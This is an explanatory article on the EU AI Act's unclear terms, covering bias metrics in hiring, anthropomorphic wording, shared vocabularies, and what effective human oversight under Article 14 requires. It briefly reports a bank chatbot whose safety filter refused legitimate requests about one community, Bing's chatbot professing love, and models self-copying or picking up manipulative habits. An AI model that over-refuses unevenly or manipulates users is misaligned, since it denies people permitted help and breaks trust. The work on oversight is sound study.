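The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, narrowed the meaning of "safety function" but kept an alternative test, under which a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A machinery engineer who judges a system only by its purpose can therefore still misclassify it.

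Much of the confusion over "transparency" comes from research. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They quote the 2021 draft, and the complaint fits the final text less well because its main duties concern different people. Article 13 covers what deployers need to know, Article 50 covers telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and Article 86 covers explaining a decision to the person it affects.

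The definitions proposed to resolve this confusion also conflict. Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 58 papers on the Act, treat transparency as an umbrella term for explainability (information about why a system produced an output) and interpretability (a person's ability to understand the output and give it meaning). Teodorescu and colleagues define interpretability in one place as a property of simple models whose workings people can easily understand, and in another as how well experts can understand an algorithm's outputs. A company that promises "interpretability" in a contract could mean any of these three things.

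"Alignment" may become the next such word. The Act mentions "alignment with human intent" in connection with general-purpose models. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the term covers aims that need very different audits. For example, a test for demographic bias doesn't show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. An authority that orders an "alignment audit" therefore has to specify which of these aims the audit should cover.

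### "Bias" in a hiring tool

Sometimes people know exactly what each of them means by a word and still disagree about a particular case. Suppose a tool sorts applications for a technician's job, and somebody later finds out which applicants were suitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable for the job | 60 | 40 |
| Suitable, and the tool advances them | 45 | 30 |
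| Unsuitable, but the tool advances them | 4 | 6 |
| All whom the tool advances | 49 | 36 |

*Demographic parity* requires the tool to advance the same share of each group. The tool advances 49% of the men and 36% of the women, so it fails. *Equal opportunity* requires it to advance the same share of the suitable applicants in each group. It advances 45 of 60 suitable men and 30 of 40 suitable women, which is 75% of both, so it passes. It also passes *equalised odds*, which also requires it to advance the same share of the unsuitable applicants in each group (here 10% of both).

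Teodorescu and colleagues want companies to publish all three measures, but they define equalised odds wrongly. They compare two shares between groups: the share of suitable applicants that a tool advances and the share that it rejects. The two shares always add up to 100%, so the definition only repeats equal opportunity. A tool could advance 10% of unsuitable men and 40% of unsuitable women and still meet this definition.

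No adjustment lets a useful tool pass every measure here. Let *t* be the share of suitable applicants whom the tool advances, *f* the share of unsuitable ones, and *p* the share of a group that is suitable. The tool advances *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of that group. If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, the gap between the groups is

(*t* − *f*) × (*p*_men − *p*_women) = (0.75 − 0.10) × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.13,

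the 13 percentage points in the table. The gap disappears only if both groups contain the same share of suitable people, or if *t* equals *f*, which means that the tool can't tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

The company could lower the pass mark for women until the tool advances 49 of them, say 36 suitable and 13 unsuitable. The tool would then satisfy demographic parity, but a suitable woman would have a 90% chance of advancing, compared with 75% for a suitable man.

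Under the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, a neutral-looking criterion is indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it by a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The gap between 49 and 36 may be enough to make the employer explain itself, but the result depends on why the gap exists, which the numbers in the table don't show. The employer has a good argument if the tool rewards an electrical certificate that the work requires, but a much weaker one if it rewards an unbroken career, which favours people who haven't taken time off to raise children.

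The lower pass mark for women is also legally risky, because it treats applicants differently by sex. EU law allows some measures favouring an under-represented sex, within narrow limits, while US federal law forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests. So an engineer who "removes bias" as measured by demographic parity may create what a lawyer calls direct discrimination.

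The figures also depend on who decided that 60 men and 40 women were suitable. Companies often rely on managers' ratings of past employees. Suppose 50 of the women were really suitable, but managers missed ten of them, and the tool advanced one of those ten. The tool would then have advanced 31 of 50 suitable women, or 62%, compared with 75% of suitable men. It would have passed the equal-opportunity test only because the test used the same faulty ratings as the tool.

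Even if everyone accepted a glossary entry specifying which measure "bias" refers to, whoever lost the argument would say that the tool is unbiased but unfair, and the dispute would continue over what "unfair" means. The ISO/IEC entry covers any systematic difference in treatment, without specifying which measure applies. That arguably includes preferring suitable applicants to unsuitable ones.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, in its current text, limits the relevant biases to those with certain effects, including "discrimination prohibited under Union law". That is sensible, but a data team then cannot finish its list of biases without a legal view on which differences an employer could justify.

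The same article also requires data to be "sufficiently representative", so a team must choose which group the data should represent. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists four options for hiring data: the general population, the workforce in the occupation, the people who apply, or the qualified applicants. In the paper's example, women are half of the applicants but 40% of the qualified ones. A team could match either share, but each would require different data.

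The meaning of "bias" affects which data a company may lawfully use. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary, for biases with the effects that Article 10 lists, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. An engineer trying to comply, but who understood "bias" in the ISO/IEC sense, might break the law by collecting applicants' ethnicity to study a harmless difference.

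### "Understand" and "interpret"

The AI Act also borrows everyday words for mental activity. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026), written by a developmental psychologist and two technologists, argues that this does damage. Words such as "learning", "memory" and "trust" come from the study of people and carry assumptions, such as that the same self persists over time or that behaviour reveals inner states. Someone told that an AI agent has a good "track record" may give it more freedom, as they would a reliable employee. But good behaviour in familiar conditions may be a poor guide to behaviour in unfamiliar ones, and an agent has no character that would carry over.

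Their opening example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a journalist in February 2023. Microsoft said that long conversations confused the model. It limited their length and offered a choice of tones. The authors think that describing the chatbot as confused made some remedies, such as software that detects when outputs drift from their usual pattern, easier to think of than others. They concede that they can't show that a different description would have changed the engineering, and that limiting the length of conversations makes sense under either description.

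The argument has mixed success when applied to the AI Act. One objection is that Article 14 describes oversight as a relationship between two minds, because it calls for overseers to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations and to "correctly interpret" its output. Another is that this wording makes an overseer who "understood" the system but still used it wrongly appear to be at fault, rather than whoever failed to build in safeguards.

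In the European Commission's text, "understand" and "interpret" describe what the "natural persons" overseeing a system must be able to do. The sentence doesn't attribute understanding to the machine. A pilot can understand the limits of an autopilot, and a doctor can interpret an X-ray, without thinking the equipment has a mind. The article also requires providers to design systems for effective oversight before anyone starts overseeing them, which weakens the worry about blame.

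The proposal to replace "understanding" with "verified input-output correspondence" would remove the duty to put overseers in a position to know what the system does badly, and substitute a test of the system. The criticism that "understand" doesn't indicate how anyone would check is correct, though. An overseer might pass a written quiz on the system's limits and still miss its errors.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues' objection to describing systems as ones that "continue to learn" after sale is weak for a different reason. They accept that training is a kind of learning, because it changes the model, and they criticize using the word for agents whose internal settings no longer change. But the Act's phrase can apply to systems that keep training after sale, and those systems do learn in the sense they accept.

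Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative" techniques. If a chatbot picks up manipulative habits in training that nobody intended, it is unclear whose purpose counts. The Act reduces this problem by covering systems that have either the objective or the *effect* of distorting behaviour, and by not requiring that the provider or deployer intended the harm. A provider's lawyer would probably still rely on the word "purposefully".

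The paper proposes a six-question check for documents and a list of 37 terms, some of them borrowed words to avoid and others replacements. Companies can't drop the legal words, so the authors recommend using the new terms internally and recording how they correspond to the law, which adds another vocabulary to translate. The paper is a conceptual analysis and offers no evidence that teams who use the new terms make better decisions.

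### Definitions and shared vocabularies

The most direct remedy is to define the term in the law. This works well for "risk", because anyone who looks up the definition learns that late deliveries don't count. But the words in a definition may need defining too. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of the Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system, which exclude some software because of its "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust its output, without specifying how limited that capacity must be.

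Their study also has the most direct evidence on whether definitions help. The researchers built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act's risk categories, with definitions, examples, links to the law and an expert to contact. Eleven employees each classified a system of their own while the researchers watched, and another 67 used the tool alone. The 67 opened definitions and examples more than any other kind of help. Only six clicked through to the expert, although expert help received the highest rating in the survey afterwards. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about whether other EU product laws apply and require an outside assessment.

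The researchers recorded clicks and opinions, which show that people want definitions and examples and that many said they helped. These data don't show whether people classified their systems correctly, and the study had no comparison group working only from the text of the Act. Opinions are also a poor way to detect misread terms, since an engineer who reads "safety component" in the machinery sense will feel confident and report no difficulty.

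The Commission has also explained some of the Act's terms elsewhere. In its 2023 request for AI standards, it told the European standards bodies that "accuracy" means a system's ability to perform its task, not just the statistical measure of that name. This helps standards writers, but providers who read only the Act won't see it.

Vocabularies from ISO and IEC are more detailed, and engineers already use them. Besides ISO/IEC 22989, they include ISO/IEC 25059, which lists the qualities an AI system can have. It distinguishes a user's ability to intervene in a system from an operator's ability to intervene in time to prevent harm, which is useful to a team designing human oversight. But "operator" in ISO/IEC 25059 means someone who runs the system, while in the AI Act it covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, among others. A team has to translate ISO/IEC wording into the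 Act's terms before using it in a legal file. Where the two conflict, as they do on "risk", the Act prevails.

Golpayegani's doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (2025), makes such vocabularies readable by software. Its AI Risk Ontology, AIRO, formally defines concepts such as a system, its purpose, its risks and the people affected, and the relations between them. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, supplies specific entries for these concepts. Once a company has described its system in these terms, a program can compare the description with the conditions in Annex III of the Act and flag a likely high-risk use. Golpayegani tries this on real cases, including VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence. The thesis also shows how to turn the records into "AI Cards",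 summaries that both people and software can read.

This lets two companies that use the same entry for "deployer" exchange files without renegotiating what the word means. But the program still depends on whoever fills in the description. If an engineer enters "improve traffic flow" as the purpose of software that also prevents collisions, the program will consistently process the wrong answer. The thesis surveyed people on how useful they found AI Cards, which doesn't show whether a lawyer and an engineer who read the same card would understand it the same way.

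### MARLA, a common map of the work

Another approach keeps the legal wording and sets out who has to talk to whom, and when. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an engineer who has to "assess robustness" will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer will think of obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily judge whether the other's answer is good enough.

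MARLA stands for *map* (translate a legal requirement into something testable), *assess* (carry out the tests), *report* (put the results into a form that others can compare), *learn* (collect lessons from many such cases) and *adapt* (change the tests, the guidance or even the law). Each stage has a legal description and a technical one, so that lawyers and engineers can recognise the same piece of work. For example, a lawyer can see the assessment stage as producing evidence of compliance, while an engineer can see it as exercising professional judgement where no threshold exists.

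The team behind the scheme tried it with BIL, a Luxembourg bank whose chatbot serves customers in several languages. The team began with seven categories of people whom the chatbot might treat unfairly, and expanded them to eleven after mapping the requirements with customer-service staff. The staff then sketched more than a hundred test challenges in English, French and German, which led to thousands of test runs. The chatbot made no openly discriminatory remarks, so a team that understood "bias" as offensive language would have reported success. But the chatbot's safety filter refused some legitimate requests that mentioned one community while accepting equivalent requests that mentioned another.

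A second trial involved Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps organisations assess risks to personal data. The testers had no data-protection specialist to determine the correct answers, so they had to assume them. Even if the lawyers and engineers agreed on what "accuracy" meant, they would still not know how accurate the agent was.

MARLA doesn't specify how to turn any requirement into a test, which the paper acknowledges is the real difficulty. The paper describes MARLA's contribution as organisational. It also acknowledges that the trials don't show that MARLA improved anything, since nobody ran the same projects without it. The bank might have found the faulty filter simply because it involved people who talk to customers every day.

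A fairly cheap experiment could test most of these remedies. Researchers would give lawyers, engineers and sector specialists the same ten systems to assess, with a glossary, an AI Card or a MARLA map for five of the systems and only the legal text for the other five. They would count how often people from different professions reached the same answer, and how often that answer was right. None of the work described here on these remedies includes such a comparison.

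## What "effective human oversight" requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight without defining "effective". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option. Article 14 narrows the choice somewhat by setting an aim, dividing the work between provider and deployer, and listing five things that overseers must be able to do.

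### The text of Article 14

Oversight under Article 14 aims to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, not a company's own losses. How small the risk must become is left undefined. Oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The overseer is therefore there to catch errors that design and testing failed to remove, which are probably harder to spot than average.

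A provider may combine built-in measures with measures left to the deployer, and Article 14 does not prioritise either kind. The words "when technically feasible" leave open whether a provider must build a feasible but expensive measure or may tell the deployer to hire more staff instead. Under the AI Act's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but may organise their own resources. Neither article limits how long an overseer's shift lasts or how many systems one person watches.

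Paragraph 4 lists the five abilities. Nearly all the difficulty is in a few small words.

| What overseers must be able to do | Open words | What the words leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | "properly", "relevant", "duly" | Whether overseers must know why the system fails or only when; whether they watch constantly, make spot checks or wait for alarms |
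| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | "remain aware" | Whether one warning in a training course is enough; whether anybody has to rely on the system less |
| Interpret its output | "correctly" | Who decides what is correct when experts disagree about what a score means for one applicant |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | "in any particular situation" | Whether overseers are free to override if they must justify each override to a manager |
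| Intervene or stop the system | "similar procedure", "safe state" | What may replace a button; what condition is safe for this system in this use |

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities, so a provider can argue that some of them matter little for its product or don't apply at all. Since oversight must be commensurate with the risks, a riskier system clearly needs more of it. It is unclear whether a small company may also do less because oversight is expensive. Paragraph 4 requires only that people "are enabled" to do these things. If an overseer could have stopped the system and didn't, that doesn't by itself prove that the provider broke the law.

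Even the two-person check for remote biometric identification is partly vague. The number of people is clear, but they must confirm the match "separately", which is open to interpretation. The AI Act's *Recital 73* allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and it suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. It doesn't settle whether the second person may see the first person's verdict.

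Even checkers who work completely separately may make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches they see. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if 8% of false matches are look-alikes who would fool anyone, both will confirm all of those, and adding the second checker cuts the error rate only from 10% to about 8%.

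### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The best-known attempt to define "effective" comes from a team of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and a psychologist. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what an overseer needs to achieve it. Their answer is that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

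- causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through;
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due weight.

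The traffic software from earlier shows what happens when just one of these is missing. Suppose it shortens a pedestrian phase, so slow walkers are still on the road when cars get a green light.

An operator without causal power sees this, stays calm and presses the stop button, but nothing happens because a cable is loose. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. Reporting a problem would be another pseudo-option in a control room whose managers ignore whatever operators report.

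An operator without epistemic access has a working button and intends to use it when needed, but the console shows only how long cars wait. Those waiting times look excellent, so the operator sees no reason to press the button.

Self-control is harder to separate from the other conditions. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. That person lacks self-control but also stops knowing what the vehicles are doing, so two conditions fail together, which the paper accepts can happen. A clearer example of failed self-control is an operator who sees the walkers, knows about the button and wants to press it, but freezes in panic.

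Finally, an operator with unfitting intentions notices the problem and could easily stop the system, but waits until rush hour is over because the city pays a bonus for short queues. An operator can have fitting intentions without noble motives. For example, one who cares only about keeping the job still intends to prevent accidents if accidents get operators fired.

The cases support the claim that an overseer needs all four, but it is less clear how anyone would establish in advance that an overseer has them. Sterz and colleagues count knowledge as sufficient when the overseer knows enough to achieve the relevant objectives. An investigator can therefore always conclude after an accident that the operator knew too little, but a trainer cannot use the definition to decide beforehand how much to teach. The paper treats this vagueness as essential, because a factory robot and an admissions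 tool need different kinds of oversight, and it leaves aside how much effectiveness is enough. Some of the vagueness of "effective" therefore remains in "sufficient" and "fitting".

The definition is more useful for finding gaps. Most of paragraph 4 fits it well. Overriding and stopping are forms of causal power and self-control, and understanding and interpreting are forms of epistemic access. But Article 14 mentions interpreting the system's output but not its input. The operator in the traffic example may interpret "junction clear" correctly and still need to know that snow has covered the camera.

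Article 14 also has almost nothing on the overseer's intentions, which matter even in ordinary workplaces where nobody means harm. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a human resources manager has to pick the best candidates and also watch the hiring software for unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the two jobs conflict. A stop button won't resolve that conflict, but the employer could give the oversight to somebody else. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers can't prevent ill will.

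According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. So it would be unfair to blame the operator with the loose cable, whose presence in the control room gave only the appearance of oversight. People seem to share this intuition. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. This finding is about how people see their own role, and doesn't show that giving them a choice prevents crashes.

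### Human in the loop and meaningful human control

People often describe oversight as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the output takes effect. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI took a broader view, according to Griesel and Matschak's *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (2025). The white paper also counted reviewing decisions afterwards, monitoring a system while being able to switch it off, and building in limits at which the system hands over to a person.

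Nobody could approve every signal change in a city, so the traffic operator oversees the software from outside the loop. A clerk who has to click "approve" on 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day is in the loop but has 72 seconds for each, which may be too little time to find anything wrong. Article 14 generally requires that a person be able to intervene, but it reserves the final decision for a person only in the biometric check. In a 2021 policy paper, the Commission went further and called for humans always to make the final decision when AI helps with law enforcement, migration or asylum.

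"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In an influential definition from 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require that a system respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and that somebody involved in its design or use understand its abilities and their own moral responsibility. A car's automatic emergency brake might satisfy this through its designers, although nobody oversees it in the half-second when it acts. Article 14, by contrast, requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use.

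Sterz and colleagues use "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. This is harmless in their paper, but a compliance team should be wary of it because "meaningful" has a separate function in data protection law.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, if the decisions affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. The right may therefore not apply if a human took part in the decision, which gives companies an obvious reason to involve one. European data protection authorities responded with guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from somebody with the authority and competence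 to change the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused somebody a loan after receiving such a score. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person formally decides on the loan.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a company can meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The EU's data protection bodies had been more hopeful in 2021, suggesting that qualified human oversight could help to secure the Article 22 right. Laux and Ruschemeier seem right, because Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do, while SCHUFA concerns what actually determined the result. If a loan officer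 may overrule the score at any time but hardly ever looks at anything else, the bank may have a well-designed oversight arrangement, yet the score still determines the results. A high rate of agreement between the officer and the score wouldn't prove this by itself, since a careful officer would also agree with a good score most of the time.

The opposite can happen too. An officer who weighs every application personally is meaningfully involved in each decision, but may have no way to discover that the score systematically underrates people who recently moved to the country. The oversight is then poor, even though Article 22 may not apply to those decisions.

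The UK wrote the test into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anybody assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets organisations take many more automated decisions without qualifying for one of the old exceptions, provided they offer safeguards such as a chance to contest the result and obtain human intervention. Restrictions remain for sensitive data. A UK company therefore has less to gain than an EU one from adding a reviewer who only clicks "approve".

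### Being aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why.

Over-reliance is hard to prevent partly because it often seems reasonable to the overseer. Suppose a system makes one serious error in 1,000 cases and an overseer reviews 100 cases a day. On average, two working weeks pass between errors, and on most days careful checking has no visible benefit. Sterz and colleagues describe how attention then moves to other tasks, and how a long run without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". An overseer who knows all of this might still become less careful.

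Yet Article 14 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system, and nobody has to show that awareness reduces it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the duty as a notification requirement, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They reject that reading because the article's first paragraph requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing would make that requirement pointless. Their argument is good, but a court might not accept it, since a provider can reply that a clear manual does enable overseers to remain aware. The most literal reading also leaves out some promising remedies, such as a lighter caseload, which may well reduce over-reliance without making anybody more aware of it.

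The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control over the problem than the deployer. Providers control the interface and the instructions, while deployers control workload, training, working conditions and whether overseers have to answer for results. Research links all of these to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a deployer's duty to supply competent and supported overseers should extend to the causes it controls. They call this interpretation plausible rather than settled. If an exam board's overseers let errors through at the end of ten-hour shifts, the provider will blame the shifts and the board will blame the interface. The Act gives an authority no clear way to divide responsibility between them.

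A case against either of them would be hard to prove. One wrong approval doesn't show bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Establishing a pattern takes many decisions, and repeating the process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on expert psychologists, who could look at time stamps, for example. Forty approvals in two minutes would suggest that nobody was reading.

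The expert also needs to know what the overseer should have decided, which may be in dispute. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from earlier research, a provider of hiring software promises impact ratios (the measure in New York City's audits) of at least 0.8. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 0.75. An overseer who lets this pass may be relying too much on the software. Or the overseer may have noticed that one more woman would have raised the ratio to 1, and decided that the numbers were too small to show much. The provider's threshold can't determine whether the overseer was right, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on any fixed ratio.

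Too much suspicion can also do harm. People sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human, a tendency called algorithm aversion. A provider worried about Article 14 could attach a caveat to every output, and overseers might then reject good ones. This would harm the deployer and any loan applicant whose correct approval an overseer reversed.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases. They chose standards because they thought an amendment to the Act was unlikely in the near future. The Act was in fact amended in 2026, but the law firm Steptoe notes that the core requirements stayed the same. Referring to research would keep the duty up to date, but it would also add another open norm. Small providers would have to work out what they must do from unsettled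 research, and Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that it is still uncertain what causes automation bias and how to counter it.

### Does an oversight duty do more harm than good?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies from around the world and raises a more basic objection. Governments let agencies use risky algorithms because a person is supposed to oversee them. But people can't do what these policies expect of them, so flawed algorithms go into use with a safeguard that doesn't work. The policies make this worse by reassuring the public and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

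The argument depends heavily on its claim about human ability. One practical reason to believe it is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Green told the *Financial Times*, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that organisations often buy AI because it should outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. But the same paper cites studies in which operators did catch errors, and it calls the evidence mixed. That is enough to reject the claim that people can never oversee AI, but it gives an agency little reason to assume that its own staff can.

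The claim about legitimacy is stronger against Article 22 of the GDPR, where adding a person can take a decision outside the rule, than against the AI Act, which mostly avoids this problem. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A provider still has to meet the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

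The Act does have one opening of the kind that worries Green. A provider can treat a system with a use listed in Annex III as not high-risk if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed, "without proper human review". The provider decides this itself before sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the reviewers may over-rely on such a system too, and Article 14 doesn't address this because it applies only to high-risk systems.

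Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It could then go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. This addresses the false reassurance, because an agency couldn't count an overseer as a safeguard until it had shown that the overseer helps. The proposal suits a welfare office better than a private employer, which has no electorate. But a regulator could require the evidence from private companies without requiring public approval, and Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "effective" already goes some way towards this.

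Another reply is that oversight was meant to be one of several safeguards. Griesel and Matschak point out that the expert group advising the Commission saw it this way, so that extensive testing might make up for weak oversight. For example, if a system errs in 2% of cases and overseers catch half of the errors, 1% of decisions are still wrong. If better testing cuts the error rate to 0.6%, 0.54% of decisions are wrong even if overseers catch only one error in ten.

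This trade has limits. Article 14 is a separate requirement, so a provider can't satisfy it through testing alone, and Griesel and Matschak think there is little room for lighter measures because the systems are already high-risk. The trade also depends on knowing what share of errors the overseers catch. If 2% of a system's decisions are wrong before oversight, a company that assumes its overseers catch half of the errors when they catch a tenth will believe that 1% of its final decisions are wrong, when the true figure is 1.8%.

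## Building human oversight and testing whether it works

A company has to build human oversight before it can measure what share of errors its overseers catch. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives detailed advice on building it in a guide that grew out of a Spanish regulatory sandbox. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA wrote it while the European standard on human oversight was still in development. The guide applies each measure to two invented systems, one that proposes how much aid a family in need should receive and one that proposes insulin doses for people with a chronic disease.

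### Measures for the five abilities

AESIA relies mostly on the provider's interface to help overseers understand and monitor a system. The interface should give each kind of user the same facts in terms they can follow. The official who grants aid sees in ordinary language whether the system is following the aid policy, how accurately it predicts social exclusion, and whether it treats similar families alike, while a technician sees the same information in technical form. The insulin system also has alerts, which either the system or the patient can trigger. AESIA doesn't specify how sensitive they should be, although an overseer who gets many false alarms will probably start ignoring alerts.

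To counter automation bias, AESIA proposes training that ends with an assessment, and a "forced error" mode in which the system is made to produce some wrong outputs. For example, the insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training.

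AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments, because an error planted in live use could have real consequences. But people who know they are being tested are probably more careful than usual. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. A deployer could do something similar wherever it can reliably withdraw the planted error before anyone acts on it, which is easier for a decision on aid than for a dose of insulin.

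To help people interpret outputs, AESIA recommends explanations that go from general to specific, language adapted to the reader, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, an official who learns that a family would have received more money at a different address has good reason to review the result.

The ability to override depends on how much autonomy the deployer gives the system. AESIA usually recommends that a person confirm each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It is wary of reviewing actions afterwards because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse. This is stricter than Article 14, which requires a person's confirmation only for biometric matches. Under either arrangement, the system should log its proposal and the person's final action. Neither AESIA nor Article 14 limits workload,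 so an official with full authority to override the system may not have time to do so.

Finally, AESIA wants every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan for restoring the service it supported. Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state", which isn't quite the same thing. A patient whose pump stops delivering insulin can become seriously ill within hours, so the safe state for a pump might be to deliver a fixed dose that a doctor set earlier and sound an alarm.

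An inspector can check some of this before anyone uses the system, but not all of it.

| Ability | What an inspector can check beforehand | What only shows in use |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | The interface displays accuracy and alerts; the manual covers known weaknesses | Whether overseers notice when accuracy drops |
| Remain aware of over-reliance | Training took place; the forced-error mode works | Whether overseers still catch errors after months of routine |
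| Interpret the output | Explanations match how the system behaves | Whether overseers draw the right conclusion about a particular family |
| Override | The function works; overseers have written authority; the log records both decisions | Whether they override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone |
| Stop | The system reaches its safe state in repeated trials | Whether somebody stops it in time |

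AESIA's list of documents to keep has 32 entries and mostly covers the middle column. Nearly all the entries are requirements, manuals and descriptions of procedures. For the forced-error mode, the provider should keep manuals that describe the function, but the list doesn't mention the overseers' results, so a company could complete it without recording whether anyone had ever caught an error.

### Checklists and experiments

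Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment with real overseers. A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been trained or there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

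A checklist takes little work and can prove, without an experiment, that something like a stop button is missing, but it can't prove that the oversight works. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because an auditor could always add another item, such as the overseer's skills or the longest permitted shift, or make the existing items more specific.

An experiment can show what share of particular errors a given group of overseers caught under given conditions. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining an output. But the results may not apply to another workplace, and the company may have to repeat the experiment when the system or the staff changes. The company also needs people who know how to run such studies, such as psychologists, whom small companies rarely employ.

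Testing whether oversight works can take hundreds of hours. Suppose a provider wants to know whether a new interface raises the share of errors that overseers catch from 60% to 70%. It needs about 350 wrong outputs per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If 5% of outputs are wrong, overseers have to review 7,000 outputs per interface, which takes about 230 hours at two minutes each. Planting errors until a quarter of the outputs are wrong cuts this to 1,400 outputs and about 47 hours, but overseers who see errors that often are likely to stay more alert than they would at work.

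Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result even when the oversight is useless. It might show that every overseer has attended the course and every button works, though the overseers catch no errors. It would make more sense to use the checklist to reject arrangements that can't work and then test the rest, with larger tests where errors do more harm.

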